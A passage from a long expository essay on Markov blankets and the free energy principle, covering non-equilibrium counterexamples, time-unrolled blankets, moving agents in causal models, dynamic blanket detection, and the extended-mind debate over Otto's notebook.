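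In a comment on this work, *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) calls the derivations "largely correct" but not fatal to the principle. Sakthivadivel agrees that a theory about momentary states is unsuited to certain simple systems, and conjectures that a version about whole paths through time would restore the principle's explanatory power.

### Equilibrium and life

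The belief that sparse coupling yields a blanket isn't baseless, because it is correct for many systems in thermodynamic equilibrium. In equilibrium the probability of a state depends only on its energy. If internal and external states do not interact directly, the energy is a sum of two parts:

energy = E₁(internal, blanket) + E₂(blanket, external)

At equilibrium, the probability of a state is proportional to exp(−energy), with temperature absorbed into the units. Since the energy is the sum E₁ + E₂, the probability is proportional to exp(−E₁) × exp(−E₂). Once the blanket is fixed, the first factor depends only on the inside and the second only on the outside, so the inside and outside are conditionally independent. However, a living organism is not in equilibrium with its surroundings, so this argument does not apply to it directly.

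Aguilera, Poc-López and colleagues (2022), in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*, therefore tested two standard models away from equilibrium. One consists of two coupled Lorenz systems, the chaotic equations that also drove the soup. Each system has three variables but affects the other through only one, and these two connecting variables form the candidate blanket. An earlier paper by Friston and others had found a blanket in this model by replacing the true distribution with a normal one, but did not claim that the true system had one. Aguilera and colleagues ran ten million trajectories and used them to estimate the true distribution. The conditional mutual information was clearly above zero, but close to zero in a control without the coupling.

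The other model is a network of six binary units, or "spins", small enough that every probability can be calculated exactly. The spins influence one another at random strengths, with no direct links between internal and external spins. When the influences between any two spins are equal in both directions, the network is in equilibrium and the conditional mutual information is zero, as expected from the energy argument. When they are unequal, it is positive. Aguilera and colleagues computed it for 10,000 random sets of influences and compared it with entropy production, which measures how easily one could tell a film of the system from the same film run backwards. The two rose together, so networks farther from equilibrium were also farther from having a blanket, especially near the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

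Systems with more than six variables might behave differently. According to Aguilera and colleagues, *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022), an earlier comment on the study of linear systems, argues that blankets may appear when there are very many states and each interacts only with its neighbours. They consider it speculative that such systems are guaranteed to have blankets. The idea is at least reasonable, because in a large body most of the inside is far from most of the outside. But a blanket that emerges only when the boundary is many layers thick is a poor match for a cell membrane, which is thin.

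### Conditioning on history

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022), in *Embracing sensorimotor history*, go further than saying that the present blanket may fail to screen. In this commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, they argue that there is often positive reason to expect it to fail. The reason comes from information theory. If a variable Z gets all its information about X through Y, then Z can't share more information with X than Y does, since processing cannot create information, as TU Berlin's *Fundamental Inequalities* puts it. The rule is called the data processing inequality. *Causal blankets* (2020) had already applied it to blankets, and the argument goes as follows:

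1. Suppose the present sensory and active states screen the inside from the outside.
2. Then the inside shares no more information with the outside than those present states do.
3. But an organism with a memory can know more about its surroundings than its senses and muscles reveal at this moment.
4. So for such an organism, the present sensory and active states are not a blanket.

Memory can give internal states information about the environment that the present blanket state lacks. A person who closes their eyes, for example, still knows where the door is. Suppose that an external coin E lies on a table and a sensor reads it once a second, each reading being right with probability 0.9. The present reading shares 0.53 bits with E. An internal state that stores the majority of the three previous readings is right with probability 0.972 and shares about 0.82 bits with E. This would be impossible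 if the present blanket state screened off the internal state from E, since the internal state could then share no more information with E than the blanket does. Even this simple memory breaks the condition, and a better one would break it by a wider margin. This is awkward for a theory that uses the blanket to explain how internal states come to carry information about the world.

Virgo and colleagues fix this by conditioning on the whole history of sensory and active states, a time-unrolled blanket. In the example, anyone with the full record of readings can work out the internal state, so observing it adds no information. They state that under mild assumptions the same holds for systems that act as well as sense. For instance, it is enough that inside and outside start out independent, that separate random disturbances affect them, and that no forbidden influence exists. Each new sensory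 state then gives information only about the outside and each new active state only about the inside, so learning the record never introduces a dependence between the two sides.

The division into sensory and active states is essential because a blanket state that responded to both sides at once would be a collider, like the wet pavement. Recording it would make the two sides statistically dependent even if they had been independent before.

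This repair works better as mathematics than as an account of the boundary. A membrane exists now, but a record of everything that has passed through it exists only if something has kept it. The record is also hard to use for finding agents in data, because a blanket of one sensory and one active coin has four possible states at any moment but more than a million possible histories over ten seconds. And because the assumptions are so mild, the time-unrolled condition comes close to restating the mechanical claim that the two sides interact only through the blanket, which would be true even of a rock warming in the sun.

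Defenders of the free energy principle have been moving in the same direction. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) describes a shift in recent work from states to paths, which removes the need for a steady state. This may well produce a sounder theory, but the blanket in that theory will depend on a system's past as much as on its surface.

### Blankets by degree

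If exact screening is rare, we can still ask how closely a system approximates it. Possati assigns every point in space a "blanket density" ρ between 0 and 1. This measures the degree to which internal and external states are conditionally independent given a local blanket, relative to an observer's scale. On this account, boundaries are gradients, and agents tend to move towards regions of lower density, where they are more closely coupled to their surroundings. Possati concludes that the free energy principle is a local regularity rather than a universal law.

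A graded measure is sensible, but Possati seems wrong to conclude from it that inference is possible only when ρ is below 1, on the grounds that inside and outside have no inferential coupling at ρ = 1. The original chain of coins is a counterexample. In that chain, I and E are completely independent given B, yet they share 0.32 bits of information, which passes through B. Possati's claim would be right about a wall that lets nothing through, but the two sides would then be independent even if one didn't know the wall's state. A useful measure has to distinguish these cases, and conditional mutual information does so if reported alongside ordinary mutual information.

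Pearson reports both in an October 2026 test on chemical spots. The test uses the Gray–Scott model, in which a steady feed supplies one chemical and a second chemical, which forms the spots, consumes the first to make more of itself. Pearson simulated the spots on a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel grid and collected 96,315 snapshots of individual spots from one long run. Each spot had a radius of about 21 pixels.

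The dependence between a spot's core and the ring around it, measured in bits, grows when the flow across the boundary is held fixed. The flow does somewhat better as a Markov blanket when dependence is measured by ordinary correlation. The correlation between core and ring is −0.24, and it shrinks to −0.19 when the flow is held fixed, so the flow accounts for about 38 per cent of the variance they share. Two further sets of 1,000 runs and one of 500 gave almost the same result.

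Pearson then tested whether chance could explain the remaining dependence by swapping ring values among spots with similar flows, which should destroy any link that the flow doesn't account for. The real data showed 21 to 32 standard deviations more dependence than the swapped data. Crowding, differences between lineages and the method of outlining the spots did not explain the dependence either, although a different outlining method made the correlation much weaker in one version.

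Even without a working blanket, Pearson could construct a variational free energy for the spots by treating the ring as the hidden variable and the flow as the observation. Averaged over 689 divisions, this free energy rises as a spot approaches division and falls afterwards. But a crude measure of how far a spot's profile departs from the average follows nearly the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. The model's chemistry contains no such quantities, and Pearson concludes that a well-behaved free energy is not evidence of inference.

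In the most informative experiment, Pearson thickened the boundary. He held fixed the flow and the average concentrations in a band around each spot, then measured the dependence between the core and a shell just beyond the band. As a control, he repeated this with equal-sized disks placed where there was no spot. The table shows his results converted to bits.

| Width of band (pixels) | Spots | Disks without a spot |
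|---|---|---|
| 0 (flow only) | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| 24 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

(Negative values are estimation error.) A band about one spot radius thick screens the core from what lies beyond, to within the method's precision. This supports the defenders' expectation that local coupling produces blankets of some thickness, so Pearson claims only that none of the thin blankets he tried works.

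The test is limited because it uses averages in place of the full chemical state and covers only single moments, whereas Pearson allows that a blanket may more naturally concern history. But a record of past flows would not obviously work better, because each flow depends on the concentrations on both sides and so is neither a sensory nor an active state in the sense the time-unrolled argument requires.

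The control disks are a greater problem for anyone who hopes to find agents by looking for blankets. With a band of 8 or 16 pixels, ranking regions by how well their surroundings screen them would put the gaps between the spots ahead of the spots. According to Pearson, a thick band screens a region whether or not it is a spot, because influence in the chemical field spreads only by diffusion.

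## Agents that move and replace their matter

Pearson's chemical spots drift, and he measured each spot's core and ring relative to the spot's position at the time. A structural blanket whose nodes stand for fixed places can't follow a drifting spot. Sam Eisenstat, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this difficulty to argue against defining agents with Markov blankets. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski published the argument in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) and concluded that attempts to define agents this way are "doomed". Demski later withdrew that conclusion in response to a comment by John Wentworth, but part of the problem remains.

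### Two possible paths

A physical model of three places in a row at two moments has six nodes, one for the contents of each place at each moment. An agent starts in the middle and hears a sound, which is equally likely to be high or low. It steps left if the sound is high and right if it is low. A structural blanket divides the nodes into inside, outside and blanket. This division is part of the model, so it must be the same for both sounds. The table shows how well various choices of inside nodes fit the agent.

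| Nodes counted as inside | High sound | Low sound |
|---|---|---|
| Middle before the step | misses the agent after its step | misses the agent after its step |
| Middle before, left after | exactly the agent | misses the agent, includes an empty place |
| Middle before, right after | misses the agent, includes an empty place | exactly the agent |
| Middle before, left and right after | the agent and an empty place | the agent and an empty place |

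No choice of nodes contains all of the agent and nothing else in both cases. In a longer row, with a new sound before each of ten steps, the agent has 1,024 possible paths. Covering them all takes 66 nodes, of which the agent occupies only 11 in any one history. One can still draw a blanket around the 66 nodes, but most of what it encloses is empty space. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates the same point with a grasshopper that may hop in either of two directions. Any blanket includes some empty air or leaves out part of the grasshopper.

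A fixed set of nodes can represent a moving agent if the agent takes the same path in every history. An agent that always moves one place to the left, for example, occupies a different node at each moment but the same nodes in every history. Biehl (2018) had already distinguished movement from variation between histories in his doctoral thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*. His main example is the glider, a small pattern in the Game of Life that moves across the grid until none of its original cells belong to it. A fixed set of nodes can represent this movement, because each cell has a separate node at each moment, but it can't represent a glider that takes one path in one history and a different path, or none, in another. Biehl calls this "counterfactual variation" and argues that a definition of agents has to allow for it.

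Replacing matter raises the same issue. If the nodes stand for molecules instead of places, a fixed set can include a molecule from the moment a cell absorbs it. But whether the cell absorbs it usually depends on chance and on what the cell does, so the molecule belongs to the cell in some histories and not in others.

Demski points out that we can't find an agent's Markov blanket by waiting to see where the agent moves, because conditional independence is a property of the probabilities of all possible histories. For an observer who already knows every value, no variable provides further information about any other, so every set of nodes is trivially a blanket. A modeler could instead give the agent its own node, wherever it happens to be, but would already have to know what the agent is, and so would not need a blanket to find it.

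### A blanket without a fixed place

Wentworth replied that Eisenstat's argument works only against structural blankets, because the variable that screens off the agent from its environment may be a complicated function of many nodes. Demski's example of such a variable is the temperature of an agent's skin, which is well defined even though the skin keeps moving.

Suppose the weather on the grid is equally likely to be warm or cold. After the agent's step, the left and right places each match the weather with probability 0.9, independently of each other. The agent's skin has the temperature of the place it is in, and its core matches its skin with probability 0.9. The weather, skin and core are then related exactly like the coins E, B and I, so the skin temperature screens the core from the weather.

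The skin temperature is the temperature on the left after a high sound and on the right after a low one, so no single node contains it. Holding only the left temperature fixed reduces the information that weather and core share from 0.32 bits to about 0.04. Holding both temperatures fixed reduces it to zero, but one of them is the temperature of empty air. Holding only the skin temperature fixed also reduces it to zero, and the skin temperature carries no information about where the agent is.

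Demski marked the post "no longer endorsed" and acknowledged that it needlessly assumed a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model. Wentworth, however, thought part of the argument still held. He suggested that if we know which function of the nodes is the blanket, we presumably know where the agent is. Demski disagreed, arguing that someone can know that skin temperature is a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

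The grid shows that Demski is right about this, but a different version of Wentworth's worry is more defensible. Calculating the skin temperature from the nodes requires a rule that picks out the agent in every possible history, and the blanket condition doesn't supply one. Searching for such a rule is also much harder than searching for a set of nodes, because six yes-or-no nodes have only 64 subsets, but there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ yes-or-no functions of them.

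Pearson had to supply such a rule before he could test anything. His program found the spots without using the blanket. It marked every pixel where the concentration of the spot-forming chemical was above a threshold, took the local peaks as the centres of spots, and drew boundaries between spots that touched.

Choosing a boundary in this way can also create a statistical dependence. Suppose two lamps are each on or off with equal probability, independently of each other. If we call the brighter lamp "inside" and the dimmer one "outside", choosing at random when they are equally bright, the inside and outside brightnesses share about 0.12 bits of mutual information. Pearson recognises this risk, since his boundaries depend on the concentrations he is measuring, as did those from the alternative outlining method he tried.

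### Recovering inputs and outputs

The remaining difficulty is causal. Demski's post was mainly a response to the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, who wants a boundary to have inputs and outputs. In a causal graph, the arrows represent what would happen if somebody changed a node, but the skin temperature isn't a node and has no arrows. Warming the left-hand place warms the agent only if the agent is there, so it is unclear what it means to change the skin temperature itself. Demski reported that Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" by Wentworth's reply, but thought it left open how much of this causal structure could be recovered.

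One of Demski's readers suggested using causal abstraction, a theory of when a coarse causal model correctly summarises a detailed one. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) starts with a map from the states of the detailed model to the states of the coarse one. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if intervening in the detailed model and then applying the map always gives the same result as making the corresponding intervention directly in the coarse model. The map must also reach every coarse state and itself determine which interventions correspond.

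This works for the grid if the coarse model contains the weather, the sound, the agent's position, its skin temperature and its core temperature. Warming both places makes the skin warm wherever the agent is, so it corresponds to setting the skin temperature to warm. Every other intervention in the coarse model also has a counterpart in the grid, so this is what Beckers and Halpern call a "strong" abstraction. The skin temperature therefore has a causal meaning.

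However, warming only the left-hand place has no counterpart in the coarse model. The definition leaves such interventions out, although an experimenter would find them the easiest to perform. Removing the agent's position from the coarse model makes the problem worse, because warming the left-hand place would then correspond to doing nothing, even though it can change the skin temperature when the agent is on the left. Beckers and Halpern describe a similar failure in a coarse model that records only an object's kinetic and potential energy. Changing the object's mass changes both energies but corresponds to no intervention in that model.

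Beckers and Halpern expect a stricter notion, constructive abstraction, to be the most useful in practice. It requires each coarse variable to be a function of its own separate block of detailed variables. These blocks show where each coarse variable is located in the detailed model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not show this. A moving agent doesn't have such blocks, because its skin temperature depends on its position and the temperatures of the two places, and position is already a separate variable in the coarse model.

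Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, subject to some technical conditions, every strong abstraction is constructive. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, argue that there are exceptions, such as when a model represents three concepts as directions in a two-dimensional space. The moving agent seems to be another exception. If so, the suggestion to use causal abstraction is good, but it has to rely on strong abstraction, the less restrictive notion.

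The grid makes this look easier than it is, because the agent's position was given from the start. A model of physics contains only the contents of each place, so somebody still has to decide what counts as the agent. The map also has to specify the agent's position and skin temperature when an intervention puts an agent in both places at once, or half an agent in each.

If we allow arbitrarily complicated maps, we may also find structure that isn't there. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. In one experiment, they perfectly matched language models with random, untrained weights to an algorithm for a language task. Their proof is about neural networks, but it gives reason to worry about letting an agent's boundary be an arbitrary function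 of the physical state. Agreement under interventions is good evidence for a boundary only if the map is reasonably simple.

*Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), which Eisenstat also co-authored, takes a different approach and uses one model instead of two. The model consists of independent factors, and every function of those factors counts equally as a variable. Each variable has a "history", the smallest set of factors that determines it. In the grid, the factors are the weather, the sound, and the random errors in the left temperature, the right temperature and the core.

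| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| Weather | weather |
| Skin temperature | weather, sound, left error, right error |
| Core temperature | weather, sound, left error, right error, core error |

Each history contains the one above it, which puts the weather before the skin and the skin before the core. This recovers the order of causes for a variable that has no fixed place. The framework also implies that the weather and the core are independent given the skin temperature, whatever the probabilities of the factors. However, it covers only discrete variables, and it doesn't identify which of the many functions is the skin temperature. Demski had already listed its predecessor, finite factored sets, among the frameworks that did not seem to solve the problem of boundaries.

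### Detecting blankets that change

Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, try to find the rule automatically. They say earlier work treated blankets as static or tied them to fixed components, which wrongly suggested that flames, waves and organisms could not have blankets. They concede that having a blanket does not by itself make something an object, since every element of a system has one at every moment. Their algorithm therefore looks for the division into objects and environment that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves.

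The input is a series of measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature at each point along a fuse. For a single object, the model has three hidden summaries, for the object's interior, its boundary and the environment. The summaries influence one another over time, except that the interior and the environment do not directly influence each other. The user sets the maximum number of objects in the model and how many numbers describe each part.

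At every moment, each element has a label that assigns it to one of the three parts, and its measurements depend only on the summary for that part. An element can change its label, but it can't go from interior to environment without passing through the boundary. The algorithm fits the model by repeating three steps:

1. Given the current estimates of the summaries, calculate how probable each label is for each element at each moment.
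2. Given those labels, estimate how the three summaries changed over time.
3. Update the estimates of how the summaries influence one another, how labels change and how measurements depend on the summaries.

For each test system, Beck and Ramstead ran 50 rounds of this procedure at least ten times and kept the run with the best score. The score improves with fit to the data and worsens with unnecessary complexity.

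This avoids Eisenstat's objection because the labels can differ between histories. If an agent goes left in one history and right in another, its label can follow it in both. The blanket is the whole path of the boundary summary, which makes it a time-unrolled blanket.

One of the four test systems was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide. An older method, based on the forces between the balls, always found an object centred on the middle ball. The new algorithm most often labelled the moving balls as the object, whichever side they were on, and the nearly stationary ones as the environment. The boundary contained balls only briefly, during collisions. In the second most common solution, the stationary balls were the boundary, and a moving ball was the object when it was on one side and the environment when it was on the other.

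The burning fuse is a better test of changing matter, because a flame keeps moving into new fuel. Beck and Ramstead used 200 simulated flames and measured fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along the fuse and at 800 moments. In the best-scoring solution, the object was the flame and the boundary was the front and back of the burning zone. The labels moved with the flame and disappeared when it went out. Some runs labelled the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these scored lower. The interior summary mostly reflected how much heat the flame released, while the flame's position appeared in the environment summary.

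The other two tests suggest that the algorithm finds patterns of behaviour more readily than it finds things. In one, a single point followed the Lorenz equations, circling one region for a while and then switching to another. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" in between. These labels describe the motion reasonably well, but the point doesn't become part of its own environment when it changes regions.

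The last test was a simulation in which particles gather into something like a cell, with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects, and the algorithm found five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. When the membrane developed structures resembling flagella, the algorithm classified it as a different object. It also kept relabelling eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane. The algorithm can handle an exchange of particles, but it doesn't necessarily treat a developing object as the same object throughout.

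These results show that an algorithm can find a moving boundary without being told where it is, but they are weaker evidence that the boundary is a Markov blanket. The model assumes that the interior and the environment don't influence each other directly, so every solution has a blanket in the model. Beck and Ramstead report no separate test of conditional independence in the measurements, and they judge the labels largely by whether they match human intuition. They claim only that good labels help with prediction and data compression, not that the labelled objects have metaphysical significance. But they acknowledge that this version is unreliable for prediction, because it treats nonlinear effects as noise and its labels become uninformative without new data.

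Biehl takes a different approach to the problem of identity. He observes that methods which find objects separately at each moment, including Friston's method for the soup, still have to determine which object at one moment is the same as which object at the next. This is hard when, for instance, two gliders collide. He therefore evaluates whole patterns in space and time, where a pattern is a particular set of nodes together with their values in one history. A pattern x counts as an entity if, for every way of dividing it into two or more parts,

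log₂ { P(x) / [ P(part 1) × P(part 2) × … ] } > 0

To count as an entity, the whole pattern must be more probable than it would be if its parts were independent. Suppose that the agent in the grid exists only half the time. The pattern "agent in the middle, then on the left" has probability 1/4. Its two parts have probabilities 1/2 and 1/4, so if they were independent, the pattern would have probability 1/8. The pattern is twice as probable as that, so it scores 1 bit and counts as an entity. The corresponding path to the right is a separate entity in a different history, so no fixed set of nodes has to contain both.

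Biehl calculated these entities only for systems of two binary variables, and says the method is not feasible for large systems without significant approximations. The method also includes things that aren't agents, such as soap bubbles. But it allows an agent to move, replace its parts and take different paths in different histories, and it doesn't use a Markov blanket.

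## Which of many blankets bounds the mind

Searches for boundaries tend to find several at once. In the simulated cell, Beck and Ramstead's algorithm labelled the nucleus and the membrane as separate objects. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, in *The Markov blankets of life*, consider how things that each have a blanket can assemble into a larger thing with its own blanket. A person may therefore have one blanket around each neuron, another around the brain and a third around the body, and may belong to a group that has one too. Facchin, in *Extended predictive minds*, cites work that continues this nesting up to the biosphere. Biologists can study both the liver and its cells without choosing between them, but philosophers who ask where a person's mind ends have to choose one boundary.

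### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised the question in 1998 with the example of Otto, whose memory is failing and who writes what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address. Clark and Chalmers argued that Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks, just as most Americans believe that Missouri is a state even when they aren't thinking about it, and that the notebook stores his belief. The extended mind thesis is that things outside the skull can be parts of a mind, not merely useful to it. It relies on the parity principle that we should judge an external item by the same standard as something in the head that does the same job.

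Nobody disputes that Otto depends on his notebook, and opponents can agree that any explanation of how he finds the museum has to mention it while still denying that it is part of his mind. Chalmers also described a common-sense view that places the mind's boundaries at perception, where the world affects the mind, and action, where the mind affects the world. On this view, whatever comes before perception isn't mental. Otto has to read his notebook, so it seems to fall outside his mind.

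Friston's sensory and active states looked like a way to make this boundary exact. A researcher would find the blanket around the mind and then check whether anything inside it lies outside the skull. A chain of coins like those used earlier shows why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose the museum is on one of two streets, and each variable in the chain copies the one before it with probability 0.9:

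museum's street → what Otto saw last week → notebook entry → what Otto sees today → what his brain concludes

His brain reaches the right conclusion with probability 0.70 and shares about 0.12 bits of information with the museum's street. At least two variables in the chain would work as a blanket.

| Held fixed | Inside | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| What Otto saw last week | notebook, today's sight, brain | museum |
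| What Otto sees today | brain | notebook, last week's sight, museum |

In both rows, the inside and the outside share no information once the blanket variable is fixed. The notebook is inside in the first row and outside in the second, and the probabilities give no basis for choosing between these boundaries. The first row uses a past state, but a rule against past states would exclude ordinary memory along with the notebook, because present states don't screen off a brain that remembers things either.

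### The boundary where evidence arrives

Hohwy argues that one of these boundaries is special. On his account, the brain predicts the signals it is about to receive and uses the errors to improve its model of what causes them. The causes themselves are hidden, and Hohwy (2017), in *How to Entrain Your Evil Demon*, describes perception as inferring them. Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, quotes and discusses Hohwy's argument for a boundary at the edge of the nervous system, which goes roughly like this:

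1. All the brain's evidence about other things arrives at sensory receptors, including those that register the state of the muscles and inner organs.
2. If two different causes produce the same signals there, the brain can't tell them apart.
3. The brain must therefore infer everything beyond the receptors, including the rest of the body.
4. Whatever a mind must infer in this way is not part of that mind.
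5. So the mind begins at the receptors and ends where the brain delivers its predictions about movement, mainly in the spinal cord.

Hohwy illustrates the second step with an evil demon that deceives people into thinking they have arms by supplying the right signals. An ordinary person could deceive Otto in a similar way by swapping his notebook for a forgery with the wrong address. Otto would confidently set off for the wrong street, because his brain has no access to the museum, or to the original notebook, except through what he sees.

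On this view, it makes no difference how long Otto has relied on the notebook or how much he trusts it. A more direct connection to his brain presumably would matter. If surgeons gave him a memory chip that exchanged signals directly with his neurons, bypassing the receptors, the case for counting its contents as inside the boundary would be much stronger.

The fourth step is doubtful because parts of the brain also get their information about one another through signals. If an electrode produced the same signal that Otto's visual cortex normally sends, the region that plans his route couldn't distinguish the two. By the same reasoning, his visual cortex would lie outside the mind that plans the route. Facchin mentions this as the "shrinking brain" objection. Hohwy responds by ranking the candidates according to how well they keep prediction error low in the long run. Shooting a tiger reduces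 a hunter's prediction error only briefly, so the hunter and the gun don't form a lasting system. Hohwy thinks the most plausible winner is the nervous system of an ordinary organism. This answers the objection, but it means that the boundary is special because of the ranking rather than the need for inference.

Hohwy also has two objections specific to the notebook. First, it is unclear what a notebook does to reduce prediction error. Second, if Otto's brain represents the notebook and the notebook is also part of his mind, there seem to be two overlapping systems, each gathering evidence for its own existence, and so two agents instead of one.

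### Boundaries that people rebuild

Clark accepts that agents have blankets, but denies that an agent has only one or that it stays in the same place. He answers the first complaint by imagining aliens who store exact images of what they have seen in an inert internal organ. To remember something, they retrieve an image and interpret it as they would a new sight. The organ predicts nothing, yet Clark thinks we would readily count it as part of their minds. If so, parity requires us to count the notebook as part of the mind too. The notebook only has to belong to a larger system that reduces prediction error.

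In reply to the complaint about two agents, Clark compares the notebook to a blind person's cane. While the person is using the cane, it helps determine what evidence reaches the brain. If they drop it, it becomes one more object whose position they have to infer. The person survives the change, so Clark identifies the agent with a process that keeps rebuilding its boundaries. No single arrangement of blankets lasts through the life of a caterpillar that turns into a butterfly, but the transformation is part of how the animal survives. Human beings change their boundaries by learning to use new tools.

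These examples show that a boundary can move over time, but Hohwy's complaint is about a single moment. When Otto reads his notebook, his brain is inferring what is written in something that is supposedly part of his mind. Clark's point about nesting answers this better. Otto's brain is a smaller system within the larger system of Otto and his notebook, so the notebook is external to his brain but internal to the larger system. Similarly, the rest of the liver is outside any one liver cell, but this doesn't mean that there are two livers.

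For Clark, the boundary moves outward as Otto learns to use the notebook fluently and moves back if he loses it. But Clark says no blanket is privileged in itself, and the boundary also depends on what someone wants to explain. A neurologist studying Otto's memory loss has reason to stop at the brain, while a friend wondering how he gets around the city has reason to include the notebook.

Clark also admits that blankets do little to resolve the original dispute. In a 2010 experiment, Havas and colleagues found that stiffening people's faces with Botox slowed their reading of emotional sentences. This raises the question of whether facial expressions are part of understanding such sentences or only an input to it. Clark observes that asking whether the face is inside the mind's blanket doesn't help answer that question. This is a large concession, since the same point applies to the notebook.

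### What lasts in the long run

Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein think the free energy principle can help identify which blanket bounds the mind. *The Markov Blanketed Mind*, a post about their book on extended consciousness, proposes that it is the one whose contents keep prediction error low on average and over the long run. What counts as an error depends on the kind of organism and the environment it develops in, so they draw the blanket around the whole body and not just the brain. Sometimes the blanket extends beyond the body. For example, a spider continually maintains its web and uses it to detect prey, so its blanket can enclose the web too.

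Otto maintains his notebook in a similar way. Without it, he would keep finding that his expectations didn't match what he saw, and with it he can usually avoid this. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein therefore include the notebook in his mind. Their boundary depends on how he maintains and uses it. If Otto stopped updating the notebook or left it in a drawer for years, it would no longer be part of his mind. A map he borrowed for an afternoon would never be part of it. This improves on letting the boundary follow the investigator's interests, because somebody could check these facts by watching Otto.

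Hohwy uses nearly the same test and gets the opposite result. Facchin concludes that one side has misapplied the test, and that talking about blankets hasn't made the boundary easier to find. The test may also be too vague to decide the case. Otto's nervous system will probably outlast any particular notebook, which favours Hohwy if durability matters most, but Otto finds his way better with a notebook, which favours Kirchhoff and Kiverstein if performance matters most. Neither side says how to weigh durability against performance.

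### Whether the formalism presupposes the answer

Facchin, who believes that minds can extend, argues that both sides should stop using blankets to settle whether they do. He grants for the sake of argument that blankets are real boundaries of living systems. But if we assume that the mind's blanket is the boundary of the organism, we have already assumed that the notebook is outside the mind. If blankets are nested, we need a further criterion to pick out the right one, and that criterion decides whether the mind extends.

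He also argues that using the blanket to identify the system would be circular. The textbook definition gives the blanket of a chosen variable or set of variables, so one has to choose the system before looking for its blanket in a graph. Friston's soup fits this description, since he labelled eight subsystems internal and then looked for their blanket. But the objection is too strong as a general claim, because Beck and Ramstead's algorithm looks for the inside, the blanket and the outside together. Facchin acknowledges that some newer methods try to identify blankets directly from the couplings, and replies that they still find many nested ones. That reply seems right, and it means a further criterion is still needed.

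Facchin considers two such criteria. The first is the investigator's interests, which he rejects because the extended mind thesis is about what a mind consists of, not how best to study it. A person's mind isn't limited to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, just because an investigator is interested only in the hippocampus.

The second is the long-run test, which he thinks counts some things that aren't part of the mind and excludes some that are. Clothes seem to pass, because for most of people's lives they help to maintain the body temperature people need, about 36.6°C, but nobody thinks a sweater is part of the mind. Requiring one particular object to last would rule out the sweater, but Facchin replies that most people keep the same liver for life, and it helps to regulate temperature too. Now suppose surgeons remove part of a child's brain after an injury and she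 then lives a long life. That tissue was surely part of her mind before the operation, even though it was absent for most of her life. If brain tissue doesn't need to pass the long-run test, the parity principle implies that a notebook doesn't either.

A defender could add that a part of the mind must do something with information. That would rule out sweaters and livers but not the notebook, which stores an address. Facchin himself uses this requirement as a minimal standard that most theories of cognition accept, but he regards adding it to the long-run test as an admission of defeat. That is a little harsh, since a test can reasonably have two parts. Still, the information requirement is what separates the notebook from the sweater, and it does not involve blankets.

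His last objection concerns the word "internal". If it means "inside the mind's blanket", and the mind is whatever that blanket encloses, then every part of the mind is internal by definition. Otto's notebook would be internal too if it were part of his mind, so the extended mind thesis would be false whatever the facts were. Hohwy noticed in 2017 that this definition makes even Clark an internalist. The old dispute would continue, with internalists disagreeing about whether the mind includes the notebook.

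Menary and Gillett (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *Markov blankets do not demarcate the boundaries of the mind*, a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper. They accept the distinction between Pearl blankets and Friston blankets, and argue that neither kind is enough to locate the boundary of the mind. So even if Kiefer and Hohwy are right that blankets describe real structure in organisms, the notebook case remains open, because there could be one real boundary around Otto's brain and another around Otto and his notebook.

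### More than one answer

Some defenders of the formalism regard the element of choice as harmless. Parr (2020), in *Choosing a Markov blanket*, argues that precision and salience, two notions that concern how the inside and outside of a system interact, depend on the perspective one takes when choosing a blanket. Precision is the reliability a system assigns to a signal, and salience is roughly how much an action is likely to reveal. Looking in the notebook is a salient action that yields precise evidence if the blanket is at Otto's senses, but it is an exchange within the system, much like recalling an address, if the blanket surrounds both Otto and the notebook.

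Another commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper argues that we shouldn't expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary. If so, using extra assumptions to choose one isn't arbitrary, and needing them doesn't imply that boundaries are merely useful fictions. This is plausible, and it partly answers Facchin's complaint about interests. Clark notes that the boundary of a person's metabolism need not be the boundary of their thinking. Somebody's interests may determine which of these boundaries we ask about without determining where it lies. For example, the information about the museum's address is stored in the notebook, regardless of who asks.

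However, to decide whether storing the address makes the notebook part of Otto's mind, we still need a way to tell a part from an outside cause. Changing the entry would send Otto to the wrong street, but so would changing a street sign. Facchin mentions Kaplan's proposal of mutual manipulability, which requires that changing the part changes how the whole performs, and that changing what the whole is doing changes the part. Giving Otto a new address to remember changes what is in his notebook but not what is on the street sign. The test therefore seems to favour including the notebook, and one can apply it without finding a blanket.

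## Why a blanket does not say which side is inside

Even if everyone agreed that the boundary of Otto's mind runs around Otto and his notebook, a blanket at that boundary would not show which side Otto is on. The blanket condition treats the two sides alike, so it would still hold if someone called the rest of the world the agent and Otto its surroundings. The word "internal" is misleading because it suggests that the mathematics determines which side is the agent.

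### Trading names

For the three coins, the blanket condition is

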